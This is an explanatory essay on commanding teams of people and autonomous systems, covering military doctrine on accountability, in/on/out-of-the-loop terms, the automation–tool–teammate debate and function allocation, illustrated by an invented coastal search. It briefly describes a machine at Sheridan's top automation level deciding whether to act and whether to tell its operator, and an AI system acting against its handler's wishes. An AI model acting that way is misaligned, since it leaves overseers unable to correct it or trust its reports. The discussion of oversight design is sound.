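# Commanding teams of people and autonomous systems, and how they differ from automation and tools

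## What command, control and accountability mean

A human-machine team is a group of people and autonomous systems whose tasks depend on one another and who adjust to one another as they work. Armed forces, rescue services and companies form such teams when they put uncrewed aircraft, vehicles or software to work beside human crews. Commanding one means deciding what the people and machines should do, directing them while they do it, and answering for the result. Such a team differs from automation, in which a machine does a defined task in a person's place, and from a tool, which achieves nothing without a skilled user. In a team, the machine chooses some of its own actions, and people in the team rely on those choices.

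Most of the vocabulary comes from armed forces, which had to decide who could give orders to whom, and who would take the blame, long before computers existed.

### Command and control

The Australian Defence Force's doctrine publication *Command* (2024) defines command as the authority that a military commander lawfully exercises over subordinates by virtue of rank or assignment. Command has five elements: responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership. The authority is given to an individual, never to a group or institution, and that individual answers for whatever the unit does or fails to do.

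Control is narrower than command. The Australian Defence Force defines it as authority over part of the activities of subordinate organisations, and sometimes of organisations outside the commander's own, including the responsibility for implementing orders. In *Meaningful Human Command*, a study of how soldiers and robots work together, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) write that command covers the tasks of leadership, while control concentrates on execution. In practice, control is a cycle in which the commander issues plans and orders, reports come back, and the commander's staff compare what is happening with the plan and correct either the activity or the plan. Much of this can be measured, such as distances, fuel and the time a column needs to cross a river, which is why Australian doctrine calls control more of a science and command an art.

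A general who decides that supplies will go to the northern column is exercising command. The staff officer who tracks the trucks and reroutes two of them around a broken bridge is exercising control on the general's behalf. The two are easily confused because control is one of the main ways a commander commands. The distinction matters here because a commander may hand over all or part of control and still be in command.

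### Authority, responsibility and accountability

The Australian Defence Force distinguishes authority, responsibility and accountability, which are close to interchangeable in ordinary speech. Authority is the right and power to judge, act or command. Responsibility is the expectation that someone will perform a duty to commonly accepted standards. Accountability is accepting the outcomes of action or inaction, which in practice means being liable to explain what happened and bear the consequences.

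Suppose the commander of an air squadron has delegated the authority to release aircraft for flight to a duty officer, and a technician is responsible for inspecting the fuel lines each morning. One morning the technician misses a crack and signs the inspection form. The duty officer reads the form and releases the aircraft, and the pilot has to land in a field. The technician failed in a responsibility, and the duty officer held the authority to decide whether the aircraft flew. The commander was asleep at home but is still accountable, because under the doctrine commanders answer for what happens on their watch, regardless of their personal knowledge, contribution or fault.

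In practice, the technician also has to answer for the missed crack, and the commander keeps overall responsibility for the squadron's work after assigning the tasks. Delegation passes authority and responsibility for particular tasks down to a subordinate. The person who delegates stays accountable, so both must answer for the work.

Accountability in this sense differs from guilt. The Australian Defence Force attributes most errors to misunderstood expectations, or to a gap between what a unit can do and what its superiors expect of it, and warns that punishment does harm in such cases. Its main example is a 2017 raid by US forces in Yemen in which a serviceman died, the force lost an aircraft, and between four and twelve civilians became casualties. General Joseph Votel, who headed US Central Command, told a Senate committee that he accepted responsibility for all of it. Criminal liability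 requires more. Under Australia's Criminal Code, a commander is guilty of a subordinate's war crime only if the commander knew of the crime or was reckless about it, and then failed to take all necessary and reasonable steps to prevent, stop or report it.

The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025) forbids transferring accountability to a technology. An identifiable official, the "Accountable Officer", answers for the actions, decisions and outcomes of each function that uses AI. That officer may delegate authority and responsibility down the chain of command but remains just as accountable. The role passes to another official as a system moves from purchase into service, and officials must document each handover. The policy ensures that an accountable person can always be identified, but not that this person could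 have foreseen or prevented what the machine did.

### A search off the coast

In an invented case, a fishing vessel has sunk off a rocky coast late in the afternoon, and an unknown number of survivors are in the water. One coordinator runs the search with two crewed boats, six uncrewed aircraft with cameras, and a planning program. The program uses wind, current and incoming reports to divide the sea into areas and propose which boat or aircraft should search each one. It revises the plan as new reports arrive. Each aircraft searches its own area, chooses its own route around squalls, and sends back pictures of anything that might be a person, but only the boats can pull people out of the water.

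Rescue services divide the coordinator's job among several roles. Samp (2023), of the United States Coast Guard, lists a top-level manager of the whole rescue system, a mission coordinator, an on-scene coordinator and an aircraft coordinator. Rescue services also let a person's authority vary with circumstances. According to *What is required of an On-Scene Coordinator (OSC)*, a handout from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, the on-scene coordinator has more authority to start actions when communication with the rescue centre is poor.

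### Autonomy and AI agents

Autonomy in machines is also a matter of degree. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which argues for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, defines a robot's autonomy as its ability to operate without human supervision, and adds that the level can vary greatly. Hepworth and colleagues report general agreement that autonomy is a spectrum.

Even a spectrum is too simple if it suggests that a machine has a single level of autonomy, because autonomy can vary by task, conditions and time. An aircraft in the coastal search may hold its height and choose its own track within its area without help, but not be allowed to decide that a shape in the water is only driftwood. The coordinator may leave the aircraft alone for an hour in clear light, but want to approve every change of area in fog, when the cameras are nearly useless. If an aircraft drops out of radio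 range for ten minutes, it is unsupervised for that time whether or not anyone planned it. An autonomous system, then, is a machine that chooses among actions without a person's input for some task, under some conditions, for some time. Saying only that an aircraft "is autonomous" leaves out all three. Careful definitions at least name the task. For example, the test in the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, which Hepworth and colleagues describe as the most commonly cited source, is whether a system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

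Autonomy is also distinct from artificial intelligence. The Australian Department of Defence uses the OECD's definition of an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. AI can make autonomy possible, but a system can have one with little or none of the other. A program that sorts aerial photographs uses AI and may have almost no autonomy, while a simple autopilot will hold a course for hours without AI. Hepworth and colleagues give the example of a system that merges sensor data into one picture for a commander. The system makes no recommendations or decisions, though the picture may well influence what the commander decides.

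An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it plan, use other programs and act over many steps. A model that only answers the coordinator's question about tides is not an agent. It becomes one when the surrounding software lets it respond to a single instruction by fetching the forecast, calculating where survivors will have drifted, drawing up search areas, sending them to the aircraft and starting again when the first reports come in. The planning program in the search could be either, depending mostly on what its owners have connected it to and what they permit it to do. An agent doesn't need a body, and one that places orders with suppliers or changes hospital records poses the same problem of command as one that moves aircraft.

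### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe human supervision of machines by the person's position relative to "the loop", the repeating cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, finds the expression in M. J. Pedelty's 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA (*The End of the Loop*, a 2026 law article). Pedelty divided systems into those with a human in the loop and those without one.

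Human Rights Watch distinguished three levels of human involvement in robotic weapons. With a human in the loop, a robot selects targets and uses force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it does so under the oversight of an operator who can override it. With the human out of the loop, it acts without any human input or interaction. The terms also apply to civilian work. If the planning program proposes sending a boat to a sighting and waits for the coordinator's approval, the coordinator is in the loop. If it sends the boat at once and the coordinator can call the boat back, the coordinator is on the loop. If the coordinator only learns of the dispatch from a log the next morning, the coordinator was out of the loop.

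How much control an override gives a person depends on how much time and information they have to use it. Human Rights Watch therefore counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous, because it judged the supervision so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop. A coordinator who is watching six video feeds and has five seconds to cancel a dispatch isn't really supervising it. Approval in advance can be equally meaningless if the person approves everything.

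DiNapoli's more basic objection is that the answer depends on where one draws the loop. His example is adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. If the process is driving the car, the driver is in the loop, because the driver steers and switches the system on and off. If the process is keeping a safe distance from the next car, the same driver, doing the same things, is only on the loop. The same problem arises with the uncrewed aircraft that the US Air Force is developing to fly alongside fighter pilots. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, compared the pilot's part to calling plays in football. DiNapoli doubts that calling the play puts the pilot in the loop, and notes that Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former secretary general of NATO, regards a person who gives only the initial order as out of it.

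He also complains that the terms set no standard for how much a person must contribute, and that they draw attention away from the people who designed the system and set its limits beforehand. He wants the US Department of Defense to replace them with meaningful human control, the requirement that people keep enough understanding of and influence over a system to be rightly held responsible for its acts. His criticism is sound, but it applies more to loose use of the terms than to the terms themselves. The ambiguity largely goes once a speaker names the decision being discussed. For example, the coordinator who approves the search plan at five o'clock is in the loop for the plan, but out of it for every turn an aircraft makes afterwards.

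Specifying which decisions people must make matters more as officials give up on keeping a person in every loop. General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who led the command that defends North American airspace, told a Senate hearing in 2020 that his forces had to move from humans "in the loop" to humans "on the loop" to decide fast enough. He said they also had to reserve for people the decisions that ethics requires people to make. In 2024 Craig Martell, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said he no longer thought a human could be in the loop for every autonomous decision.

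### Neither a switch nor a subordinate

A helmsman who turns the wheel is operating a device, and the boat turns in response. If the boat hits a rock, the cause is the helmsman's choice, a fault in the steering, or a chart that doesn't show the rock. When the coordinator tells a skipper to search the bay, that is an order to a person, who works out how to do it, may object that the swell is too heavy, and must explain afterwards what the crew did and did not do.

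Now the coordinator sends an aircraft to search the same bay. Its software works out how, much as the skipper would, but the aircraft cannot be held accountable, any more than the boat's rudder can. Writers disagree about what the person has handed over to the machine. The Cipher Brief's *A Path to Understanding Autonomy in Defense Technology*, an opinion column by Joey Gagnard, holds that a commander can delegate control to a machine and keep command. Hepworth and colleagues go further and treat the machine as a subordinate, to which a commander delegates authority by stating an intent, as armies do in mission command. Neither view makes the machine answerable, and both leave a human commander at the top, which fits the Australian Defence Force's position that command depends on actions only human beings can perform. Human Rights Watch concludes that there may be no one it is fair to blame,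 since the commander, the programmer and the manufacturer may each have had too little to do with the act itself. Hepworth and colleagues reply that human decisions lead up to every deployment, and that responsibility can always be traced through them.

Suppose the aircraft skips a corner of the bay and a survivor drowns there. Nobody chose to leave that corner out, and the software's designers did not foresee that the aircraft would. The coordinator's instruction was neither the operation of a device nor an order to a person, which raises the questions of what it was and who is accountable for the death.

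## Automation, tools and teammates

The rescue service can use a machine as automation, as a tool or as part of a human-machine team. The coordinator's instruction to the search aircraft could be more like throwing a switch or giving an order, depending on the arrangement. The three arrangements differ in who performs the task, whose skill it needs, whether each side can redirect the other during the work, and what happens when the machine fails.

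| Question | Automation | Tool | Human-machine team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who performs the task? | The machine | A person, using the machine | People and machines, each doing parts that the others rely on |
| Whose skill does it need? | The designers', which they built into the machine beforehand | The user's | The people's skill and the machine's abilities together |
| Can each side redirect the other? | Hardly: a person can start, stop or reset the machine | One way only: the user directs the tool | Yes: people give the machine new instructions, and its reports and proposals change what people do |
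| What happens when the machine fails? | The task stops, or somebody who was not doing it has to take over | The user carries on with less help | The others have to share out its work again, once they notice |

One team member can redirect another without having authority over them. An aircraft that reports a shape in the water may lead a boat to change course, although the aircraft has no rank and the skipper is free to ignore it. People in the team can give the machine orders, but it can only influence them, through what it reports and proposes.

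### One program in three arrangements

The planning program in the coastal search can be used in any of the three arrangements without changing its code. In the first, automation, the service lets the program divide the sea into areas and send them directly to the boats and aircraft. The coordinator doesn't need to know how a life raft drifts, and after a few years probably won't know. This works until the wind data feed stops and someone who has never drawn up a search plan has to produce one in ten minutes.

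In a second service, the coordinator draws the search areas herself and uses the program only to calculate how far a raft would travel in three hours on a falling tide. The answer is useful only to someone who knows which tide to ask about, so here the program is a tool. If it crashes, she goes back to a chart and pencil, which makes the planning slower and the plan rougher.

In a third, the program proposes areas and the coordinator rejects one because a skipper has just passed floating wreckage to the south. The program reworks the rest of the plan around her change. Twenty minutes later a squall holds up two aircraft, the program warns that nobody will finish the eastern area before dark, and she sends a boat there. The program and the coordinator are a team because each has changed what the other does next. If the program crashed, she would still have the last plan and a good idea of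 the reasons behind it, but the aircraft would be left waiting for new areas that never come.

The same thing happens with software that people already use. Autor and Manyika (2025), in *A Better Way to Think About AI*, observe that experts use chatbots to try out ideas and clarify their own hunches, while novices often treat them as oracles and leave the thinking to them. Whether a program is automation, a tool or a teammate therefore depends on how people use it, within limits set by its design. A program that displays a finished plan and accepts no corrections can't be a teammate. One machine can also fall into different categories for different tasks. A car's transmission changes gear by itself, while its safety systems monitor the blind spots to help the driver. An organisation therefore has to approve a particular use of a planning program, because approving the program alone doesn't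 settle what its coordinators must know or do.

### Licklider's colleague and Engelbart's system

In 1960 J. C. R. Licklider, a computer scientist at MIT, proposed that people and computers should work as partners. Computers then could only solve problems that people had already formulated, and getting answers from them was slow. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026), a review of six decades of such ideas, recounts Licklider's complaint that if planning a battle meant waiting for twenty feet of printed numbers, the battle would be over before anyone had begun the second step of the plan. Licklider wanted computers to help people formulate problems, often by trial and error, and to take part in decisions while events were still unfolding. He called this partnership symbiosis, the biological term for two unlike organisms living in close association, and compared the computer to "a colleague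 whose competence supplements your own".

Licklider's division of labour was less equal than the word "colleague" suggests. People would set the goals, form hypotheses, choose the criteria and evaluate the results, while computers would do the routine work needed to prepare for decisions. The computer could change a commander's mind but could not set the goals, so it was not an equal in any sense that matters to command, although Tong calls the partnership co-equal.

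In his 1962 report *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Douglas Engelbart treated a person and their language, artifacts (such as computers and displays), working methods and training as one system, and he wanted engineers to develop all of it together. On this view, a rescue service that gets a better drift calculator also needs agreed names for search patterns, a drill for using the results, and coordinators who have practised the drill. In 1968 Engelbart demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and on-screen editing, all of which extended what a person at a desk could do.

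Tong traces the current debate over whether AI should be a teammate or a tool to Licklider and Engelbart. This slightly overstates their differences, since both men left the goals to people and wanted a person to stay closely involved in the work. But Licklider's user consults a separate system that may return an unexpected answer, while Engelbart's user works inside a system that the user controls.

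### Automation tools and collaboration tools

David Autor, an economist at MIT, and James Manyika, of Google, divide tools more simply, into automation and collaboration. Automation tools are closed systems that work without oversight and replace human expertise in one function, as cash machines, dishwashers and automatic transmissions do. Collaboration tools, such as chain saws, word processors and stethoscopes, multiply the abilities of a user who supplies the expertise. Automation tools have to be more reliable. Nobody would put up with a lift that regularly stuck between floors, but a laser level that is occasionally wrong still helps a builder set up a squarer frame.

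Their collaboration tools include both what the table calls tools and what it calls teams. A stethoscope and AMIE, a medical research prototype from Google that asks follow-up questions and explains its reasoning, both need a doctor, but only AMIE can change the direction of the examination. This matters for command because a hospital has to decide how much weight to give AMIE's assessments, a decision it never faces with a stethoscope.

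Autor and Manyika's main case is the loss of Air France Flight 447 in June 2009, which they tell through *Our Robots, Ourselves*, a 2015 book by the engineer and historian David Mindell. The aircraft was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when its airspeed sensors froze over, a fairly routine and temporary fault at high altitude. The autopilot could not fly without airspeed data, so it disengaged, as its designers had intended, and the pilots abruptly had control. They faced at least nineteen warning and caution messages and some inconsistent information, and they had little recent practice in flying by hand. They let the aircraft enter a stall, in which the wings no longer give enough lift, and it fell at ten thousand feet a minute. Lowering the nose and keeping the wings level, an old technique for unreliable airspeed, could still have saved them, but they couldn't make enough sense of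 the situation to find it. Mindell points out that the airplane was still perfectly good when one pilot cried that they had tried everything.

Autor and Manyika find two failures here. In routine flight the autopilot left the pilots' skills unused, and Mindell argues that those skills decayed as a result. When the autopilot stopped, it gave the crew no useful help in taking over. Autor and Manyika contrast it with the head-up display, a transparent screen in the pilot's line of sight. The display combines direction, pitch, power and airspeed into a single symbol, the flight-path vector, so the pilot doesn't have to piece them together from several instruments. Pilots use it mainly for take-off, approach and landing in poor visibility. The display doesn't fly the aircraft and the pilot's hands are on the controls all along, so there is no sudden handover if it goes blank.

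From such cases they draw the general claim that a machine meant to automate a task, but unable to do so fully, also makes a bad collaboration tool, because it interferes with human expertise without fully replacing it. Flight 447 supports a narrower claim about the handover from machine to crew. The autopilot disconnected as designed when its sensors failed, and the harm came at the handover, when the crew was surprised, lacked practice and faced a flood of warnings. A single accident can't show how much each of these contributed, or how often crews take over from an autopilot without trouble.

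The rest of their evidence is mixed. They cite an experiment in which radiologists did no better, on average, when they had predictions from a program called CheXpert. They also describe a factory that General Motors ran in Saginaw, Michigan, from 1984 to 1992, where robots tried to fit Buick bumpers to Cadillacs and spray-painted one another. The factory is an example of failed automation, but it is weak evidence about collaboration between people and machines, because General Motors intended it to run with hardly any workers.

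A case in Autor's later work counts against this claim. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) describes an assistant that Schneider Electric developed for electricians and engineers. Engineers used to review factory sensor data by hand and write reports recommending repairs. The assistant now summarises the data, drafts the recommendations and translates them for the client, and an engineer corrects the draft. The average time per report has reportedly halved. The assistant does much of the job and is useful even though it is too unreliable to go unchecked. Autor and Manyika could fairly answer that the company built it for collaboration, but that would mean partial automation itself isn't the cause of the harm. Their claim is most convincing when a person who is long out of practice must suddenly take over from a machine that doesn't show what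 it was doing.

They also state, without giving figures, that airlines have found fewer tail strikes and tyre blowouts when pilots land with a head-up display than when they use automatic landing systems. Even with figures, the weather could account for the difference, because crews may choose automatic landing in one kind of weather and the display in another. The argument about practice doesn't depend on this comparison. A service that relies on a person as its last safeguard has to keep that person in practice, so a coordinator whose plans normally come from the program ought to plan a search by hand occasionally.

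### What the machine does to the value of skill

Whether a machine requires human skill also affects the skill's value, and so how many people will learn it. Acemoglu and colleagues call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They sort technologies into five categories, and electrical work illustrates most of them.

An electric cable stripper is a labour-augmenting technology because it lets an electrician do the same job faster than with hand pliers. A lighter, quicker model of the stripper is capital-augmenting because it improves the machine. A robot that installs the cable by itself is automation. Fibre optics, computer networks and lighting that responds to people entering a room are task-creating because people had to learn to plan, install and maintain them. The remaining category is expertise-levelling technology,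 which lets less specialised workers do work that used to require experts. For example, a medical technician can read a patient's blood oxygen in moments with a pulse oximeter. Previously, one person drew the blood, another analysed it, and a doctor or nurse interpreted the result.

All five usually raise productivity, but higher productivity doesn't necessarily mean higher pay. Expertise is well paid when the work requires it and few people have it. In the United States, air traffic controllers and school crossing guards both keep traffic apart, but controllers earn about $145,000 a year and guards about $40,000, because almost any able-bodied adult can learn the guard's job in one to three days. A faster cable stripper doesn't change the need for electricians or their number, but it lets them install more cable, which can push down the price of the work, so their earnings may rise or fall.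 Automation removes the need for the skill, while levelling makes the skill less scarce, which helps newcomers but often hurts those who already had it. Only the creation of new tasks both produces demand for expertise that few people yet have and moves work from machines to people. This is why Acemoglu and colleagues call it the only unambiguously pro-worker category.

The verdict follows rather closely from the definitions. If "pro-worker" means raising the value of expertise, a technology defined as creating demand for new expertise will qualify. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves a lot out. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehousing and delivery, and the work was arguably new but poorly paid because it required little expertise. After 1980, much new work appeared in professional, technical and managerial occupations, which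 often require more schooling than the factory and clerical workers displaced by automation had, so new tasks may benefit workers in general without helping those who lost their jobs.

Three imaginary programs for aircraft maintenance differ in how they work with people. The first, the Aviation Maintenance Automator, watches through cameras and other sensors on a hard hat and tells an untrained person with a screwdriver what to do. The second, the AMT Assistant, helps a qualified mechanic by asking questions, recommending tests and procedures, and filling in the paperwork. The third, AMT Liftoff, helps aircraft mechanics retrain for spacecraft, where they would compete with hardly any experienced technicians. Acemoglu and colleagues regard only Liftoff as unequivocally pro-worker, because the Assistant may expose senior mechanics to competition from juniors.

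With the Automator, a person does the physical work, but the program does the skilled part, which is working out what is wrong and how to fix it. The worker lacks the training to tell the program's good directions from its bad ones, so an airline that held the worker accountable for a faulty repair would be blaming someone who had no way of knowing better. A mechanic who uses the Assistant can reject its recommendations, and so can fairly be held responsible for accepting a bad one.

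### The dispute over "teammate"

Some definitions of teaming are hard for a machine to meet. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, a 2023 scoping review, treats coexistence, cooperation and collaboration as steps towards closer and more interdependent contact. It reserves "teaming" for the closest collaboration, with social bonding added. If teaming requires social bonding, a coordinator and six uncrewed aircraft are not a team, even if their search goes well. The review also gives a central place to human-autonomy teaming, a concept that O'Neill and colleagues introduced in their own review.

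Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, put more weight on how the parties work together. They list five essentials: the machine has a high level of agency, it communicates, people can understand its intent, people and machine share a picture of the task and of who does what, and each depends on the other. They defend the word "teammate" by comparing two machines that a fighter pilot might trust with his life. He sets an autopilot much as he would choose a floor in a lift, but he would recoil from a dangerous mission on which an autonomous drone replaced his human wingman. He can easily verify what the autopilot does, but he cannot watch the drone all the time and has to believe that it will support him. Lyons and colleagues think that people manage such dependence with habits that evolved for cooperation among humans, and that designers should use those habits.

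People seem to accept machines as teammates easily. Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996), in *Can computers be teammates?*, ran a laboratory experiment with 56 subjects, varying whether people shared an identity with a computer and whether they depended on it. Subjects who were told that they and the computer were interdependent affiliated with it as a team. Lyons and colleagues report later research in which workers described technologies at their workplaces that they considered intelligent, and about a third regarded the technology as a teammate. These findings show that people may treat a machine as a teammate, but they don't show that the machine will behave like one when conditions worsen.

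One objection based on that gap is that members of a human team rely on being able to model one another's minds, and a robot has no humanlike mental model or sense of self. The people around it may therefore come to distrust and reject it, whatever they felt at first. The 2026 review *From testbeds to high-stakes work* cites earlier work that found lower trust, weaker shared cognition and more trouble with coordination in teams that include AI than in all-human teams. These findings fit the objection but don't prove that the cause is permanent. A service that accepted the objection would organize its people and robots as something other than a team, and only the people would have a member's duties, such as speaking up about a bad plan and answering for their share of the result.

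Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, thinks the word "teammate" misleads designers. According to Tong, he wants them to stop portraying "intelligent autonomous teammates" and to build powerful appliances and remotely operated devices, which Tong calls "supertools". Shneiderman rejects the assumption that more automation must mean less human control. Tong gives the example of a digital camera, which handles light and image stabilisation automatically while leaving the photographer in close control of the picture. Only the user gives a supertool orders and is responsible for the result. The camera is a favourable example, though, because the photographer is holding it. A search aircraft out of radio range has no user to direct it, so somebody has to decide beforehand what it may do.

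*Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"* (Sarkar, 2023) argues that when a company calls AI software a collaborator, the work of the people behind it appears to be the machine's own. Sarkar points out that nobody speaks of carpenter-hammer collaboration. With ordinary software, the credit goes to the programmers who made it and the people who use it. Most AI systems also depend on workers who label examples for the software to learn from, many of them in poor countries. Kenyan workers labelled toxic material for ChatGPT's filters for less than two dollars an hour, and many were left with lasting mental health problems. Sarkar would rather describe AI as a tool, and "human-AI collaboration" as collaboration between people at a distance.

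Part of Sarkar's case is that AI doesn't behave as a human collaborator does. The language systems he discussed learned from text alone and had no way to connect words with things, a difference he expected to shrink. His point about labour doesn't depend on that difference, but it concerns credit more than command, and someone can deserve credit without being in command. A worker who labelled photographs of life rafts deserves recognition if the search succeeds, but hardly anyone would want that worker to answer for a survivor the aircraft missed. On Sarkar's view, the user gives the orders and people remain accountable, but calling the system a tool isn't enough to determine which people.

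*Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (Robbins, Evans and Bryson, 2023) argues that collaborators must be of similar status, or at least behave as if they were, with comparable powers of intentional action and moral responsibility. A machine may have considerable freedom in how it reaches an end, but one or more people always choose the end. Those people don't have to be the ones working beside it, and most workers' AI "co-workers" will probably belong to the employer.

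Suppose the company that supplies the planning program has set it to save fuel whenever two plans look about equally good. The coordinator, who thinks of the program as a colleague who knows the tides well, accepts a plan that leaves a distant corner until last. She has in effect followed an instruction from the supplier without knowing it. On Robbins and colleagues' account, whoever chose the machine's goals is giving orders through it, and an inquiry into accountability should start with that person. A commander therefore needs to know what goals a system has been given, and by whom, before adding it to the crew.

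Richter and Schwabe (2025), in *There is No 'AI' in 'TEAM'! Or is there?*, agree with the critics that present AI lacks consciousness, intentions and an inherent understanding of goals. But they argue that team members don't all have to understand one another, as long as their contributions complement each other and serve the joint result. Their example is brainstorming, in which digital agents have taken part successfully. They also report that when agents assisted individual participants, the people contributed less than in traditional meetings. This is good evidence that software can change how a group behaves, but it doesn't show that the software is a member in the sense the critics care about. Richter and Schwabe call for transparent and accountable governance but leave open who would be accountable.

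The critics have the better case on whether a machine can be a peer. It can't be one if it bears no consequences and people choose its goals. But a skipper still has to plan around what an aircraft will do next, and thinking of it as a simple tool is poor preparation for that. "Team" is a reasonable word for this mutual dependence if nobody takes it to mean that the aircraft may give orders or share the blame.

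### People as handlers

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, compares AI systems in war to working dogs, and the people responsible for them to dog handlers. The comparison is intended to keep the idea of dependence without implying equality. A combat assault dog is highly trained and usually reliable, but nobody can know what it is thinking, and it may act against its handler's wishes. Wood prefers this comparison to two older ones. Some writers have likened autonomous weapons to child soldiers, which introduces a separate set of moral and legal wrongs and overstates the weapons' unpredictability. Others speak of centaurs, half human and half machine, which overlooks the machine's ability to do things that no person intended at the time.

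In Wood's account, handlers are familiar with an AI system in the way that pet owners are familiar with their animals. Owners often trust their pets more than an animal psychologist would, though they know far less about why the pets behave as they do. Wood therefore wants future handlers present while engineers train the system, so that they see the data and the mistakes and try to trick the system until it breaks. After a deployment, they should help the technicians find out what went wrong and have some say over retraining. A person who buys a finished system has none of this experience, much like someone who buys a trained dog and expects it to obey.

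The chain of command then runs through the handler. An officer orders the handler to carry out a task with the system's help. The handler has to judge whether using the system there would be lawful and safe, and must halt a strike if it would put too many civilians at risk. The handler is also responsible for what the system does, because allowing for its mistakes is part of the job. Wood offers this as an answer to the worry about responsibility gaps, where a machine does harm and nobody can fairly be blamed. Under the Australian doctrine on command, the officer who gave the order would stay accountable too.

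Wood himself lists ways the comparison with dogs fails. A dog's mistake is usually limited to one dog on one day, whereas an AI system may run on many networked platforms and make the same mistake on all of them. Handlers also have to watch for different signs, because dogs err out of fear or frenzy, while machines err because of faulty programming, bad training data or an enemy's jamming. Handlers may also become too attached to their machines. Wood repeats a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot, even though the robot was meant to spare soldiers such risks. He suggests pairing a handler with the software and loading it into a vehicle shortly before a mission, so that the handler can sacrifice the vehicle without losing the software.

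Wood still wants handlers to regard the systems as teammates, though he says this concerns the handler's attitude and not what the machine is. The attitude that makes a handler attentive can also make the handler reluctant to lose the machine or switch it off. He has not shown that familiarity with software works like familiarity with a dog. A software update can change a system's behaviour overnight, and a handler's instincts about the old version may then be wrong. Wood presents the approach as a sketch and leaves its technical and institutional problems to further work.

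Even this sketch gives a rescue service something definite to arrange. The coordinator would tell a named handler to search the bay, and the handler could refuse to launch in fog or could call an aircraft back. If the aircraft skipped a corner of the bay where a survivor drowned, investigators would ask the handler whether the aircraft had ever skipped corners in training, and ask the coordinator why no boat had followed it in.

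## Dividing the work between people and machines

Before anyone can give a search aircraft orders, somebody has to decide which parts of the search it should do. Engineers call this decision function allocation. The oldest method is to list everything the system must do and assign each task to the person or the machine, whichever does it better. This method ignores how giving tasks to the machine changes the person's own work.

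### Fitts's list

The best-known version is in *Human engineering for an effective air-navigation and traffic-control system* (Fitts, 1951), a report on the future of air traffic control edited by the American psychologist Paul Fitts. The report compared people with the machines of the day in 11 short statements. People were better at detecting faint lights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part, generalizing from particular cases, and exercising judgment. Machines were better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, doing routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it completely, calculating and deducing, and doing many things at once.

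In the coastal search, the list assigns machines to calculate drift and fly long parallel tracks. A skipper has just found a torn life jacket, and the list leaves the coordinator to judge whether its owner is likely to be nearby.

Some of the 11 statements are out of date. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, noted that computers could already beat people at recognising faces and reading lips in some conditions. Fitts and his co-authors had written only about "present-day machines" and admitted that they couldn't foresee what engineers would build. A more serious objection to comparing people with machines is that once somebody can describe a task exactly, an engineer can usually build a machine to do it, which leaves people with only the tasks nobody has managed to describe. The list also leaves out fatigue, boredom,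 learning and cost, and offers no advice about tasks that both do well or neither does. By 1962 Fitts himself was calling the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

De Winter and Dodou defend the Fitts list as a scientific theory that predicts which functions people will automate, not as a set of instructions for designers. It predicts this fairly well, since machines took over routine work while planning and diagnosis mostly stayed with people. But a rescue service about to buy six aircraft wants to know what it should automate, and a correct prediction of what other services have done helps only a little.

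### Ten levels of automation

Fitts's method gives each function wholly to one side. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, needed something finer for remotely controlled underwater vehicles, which could do some things alone while an operator supervised. They proposed ten levels of automation. In the coastal search, with the decision being where to send a boat, the levels would run roughly as follows:

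1. The coordinator makes the whole decision, and the computer does nothing until she hands it over to be carried out.
2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. It works out the options and suggests one, which she need not follow.
4. It selects one action, and she decides whether to take it.
5. It selects an action and carries it out if she approves.
6. It selects an action and tells her in time for her to stop it.
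7. It does the whole job and always tells her afterwards what it did.
8. It does the whole job and tells her only if she asks.
9. It does the whole job and tells her only if its program determines that she should know.
10. It determines whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell her.

The coordinator is in the loop for this decision at level five, on the loop at level six, and out of the loop from level seven upwards. The machine has the same freedom to act at levels seven, eight and nine, which differ only in what she learns later. This matters to a commander, who can't correct a machine or explain its actions to an inquiry without knowing what it did.

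Software companies now face the same choice. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column in The Straits Times, mentions reports that Amazon requires senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. This requirement is close to level five for the decision to release new code.

Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* explains that he and Verplank wanted to counter a popular belief that a system was either automated or not. Critics objected that their levels of automation gave designers no guidance, but the 1978 report was never meant to provide any. Much of the later dispute comes from people treating the levels as a recommendation rather than a description.

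### Four functions, each with its own level

A single number is still too coarse for a machine whose autonomy varies from task to task. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, dealt with this by dividing work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function has its own level of automation. One arrangement for the search might look like this:

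| Function | What the machines do | What the people do | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The aircraft point their own cameras and discard pictures of empty water | The coordinator can ask for another look | High |
| Analysing it | The program calculates drift and ranks shapes by how likely each is to be a person | The coordinator opens the top-ranked pictures and judges them | Medium |
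| Choosing an action | The program suggests which boat to send | The coordinator chooses the boat | Low |
| Carrying it out | The aircraft fly themselves | The crews steer the boats and pull survivors out | High for aircraft, low for boats |

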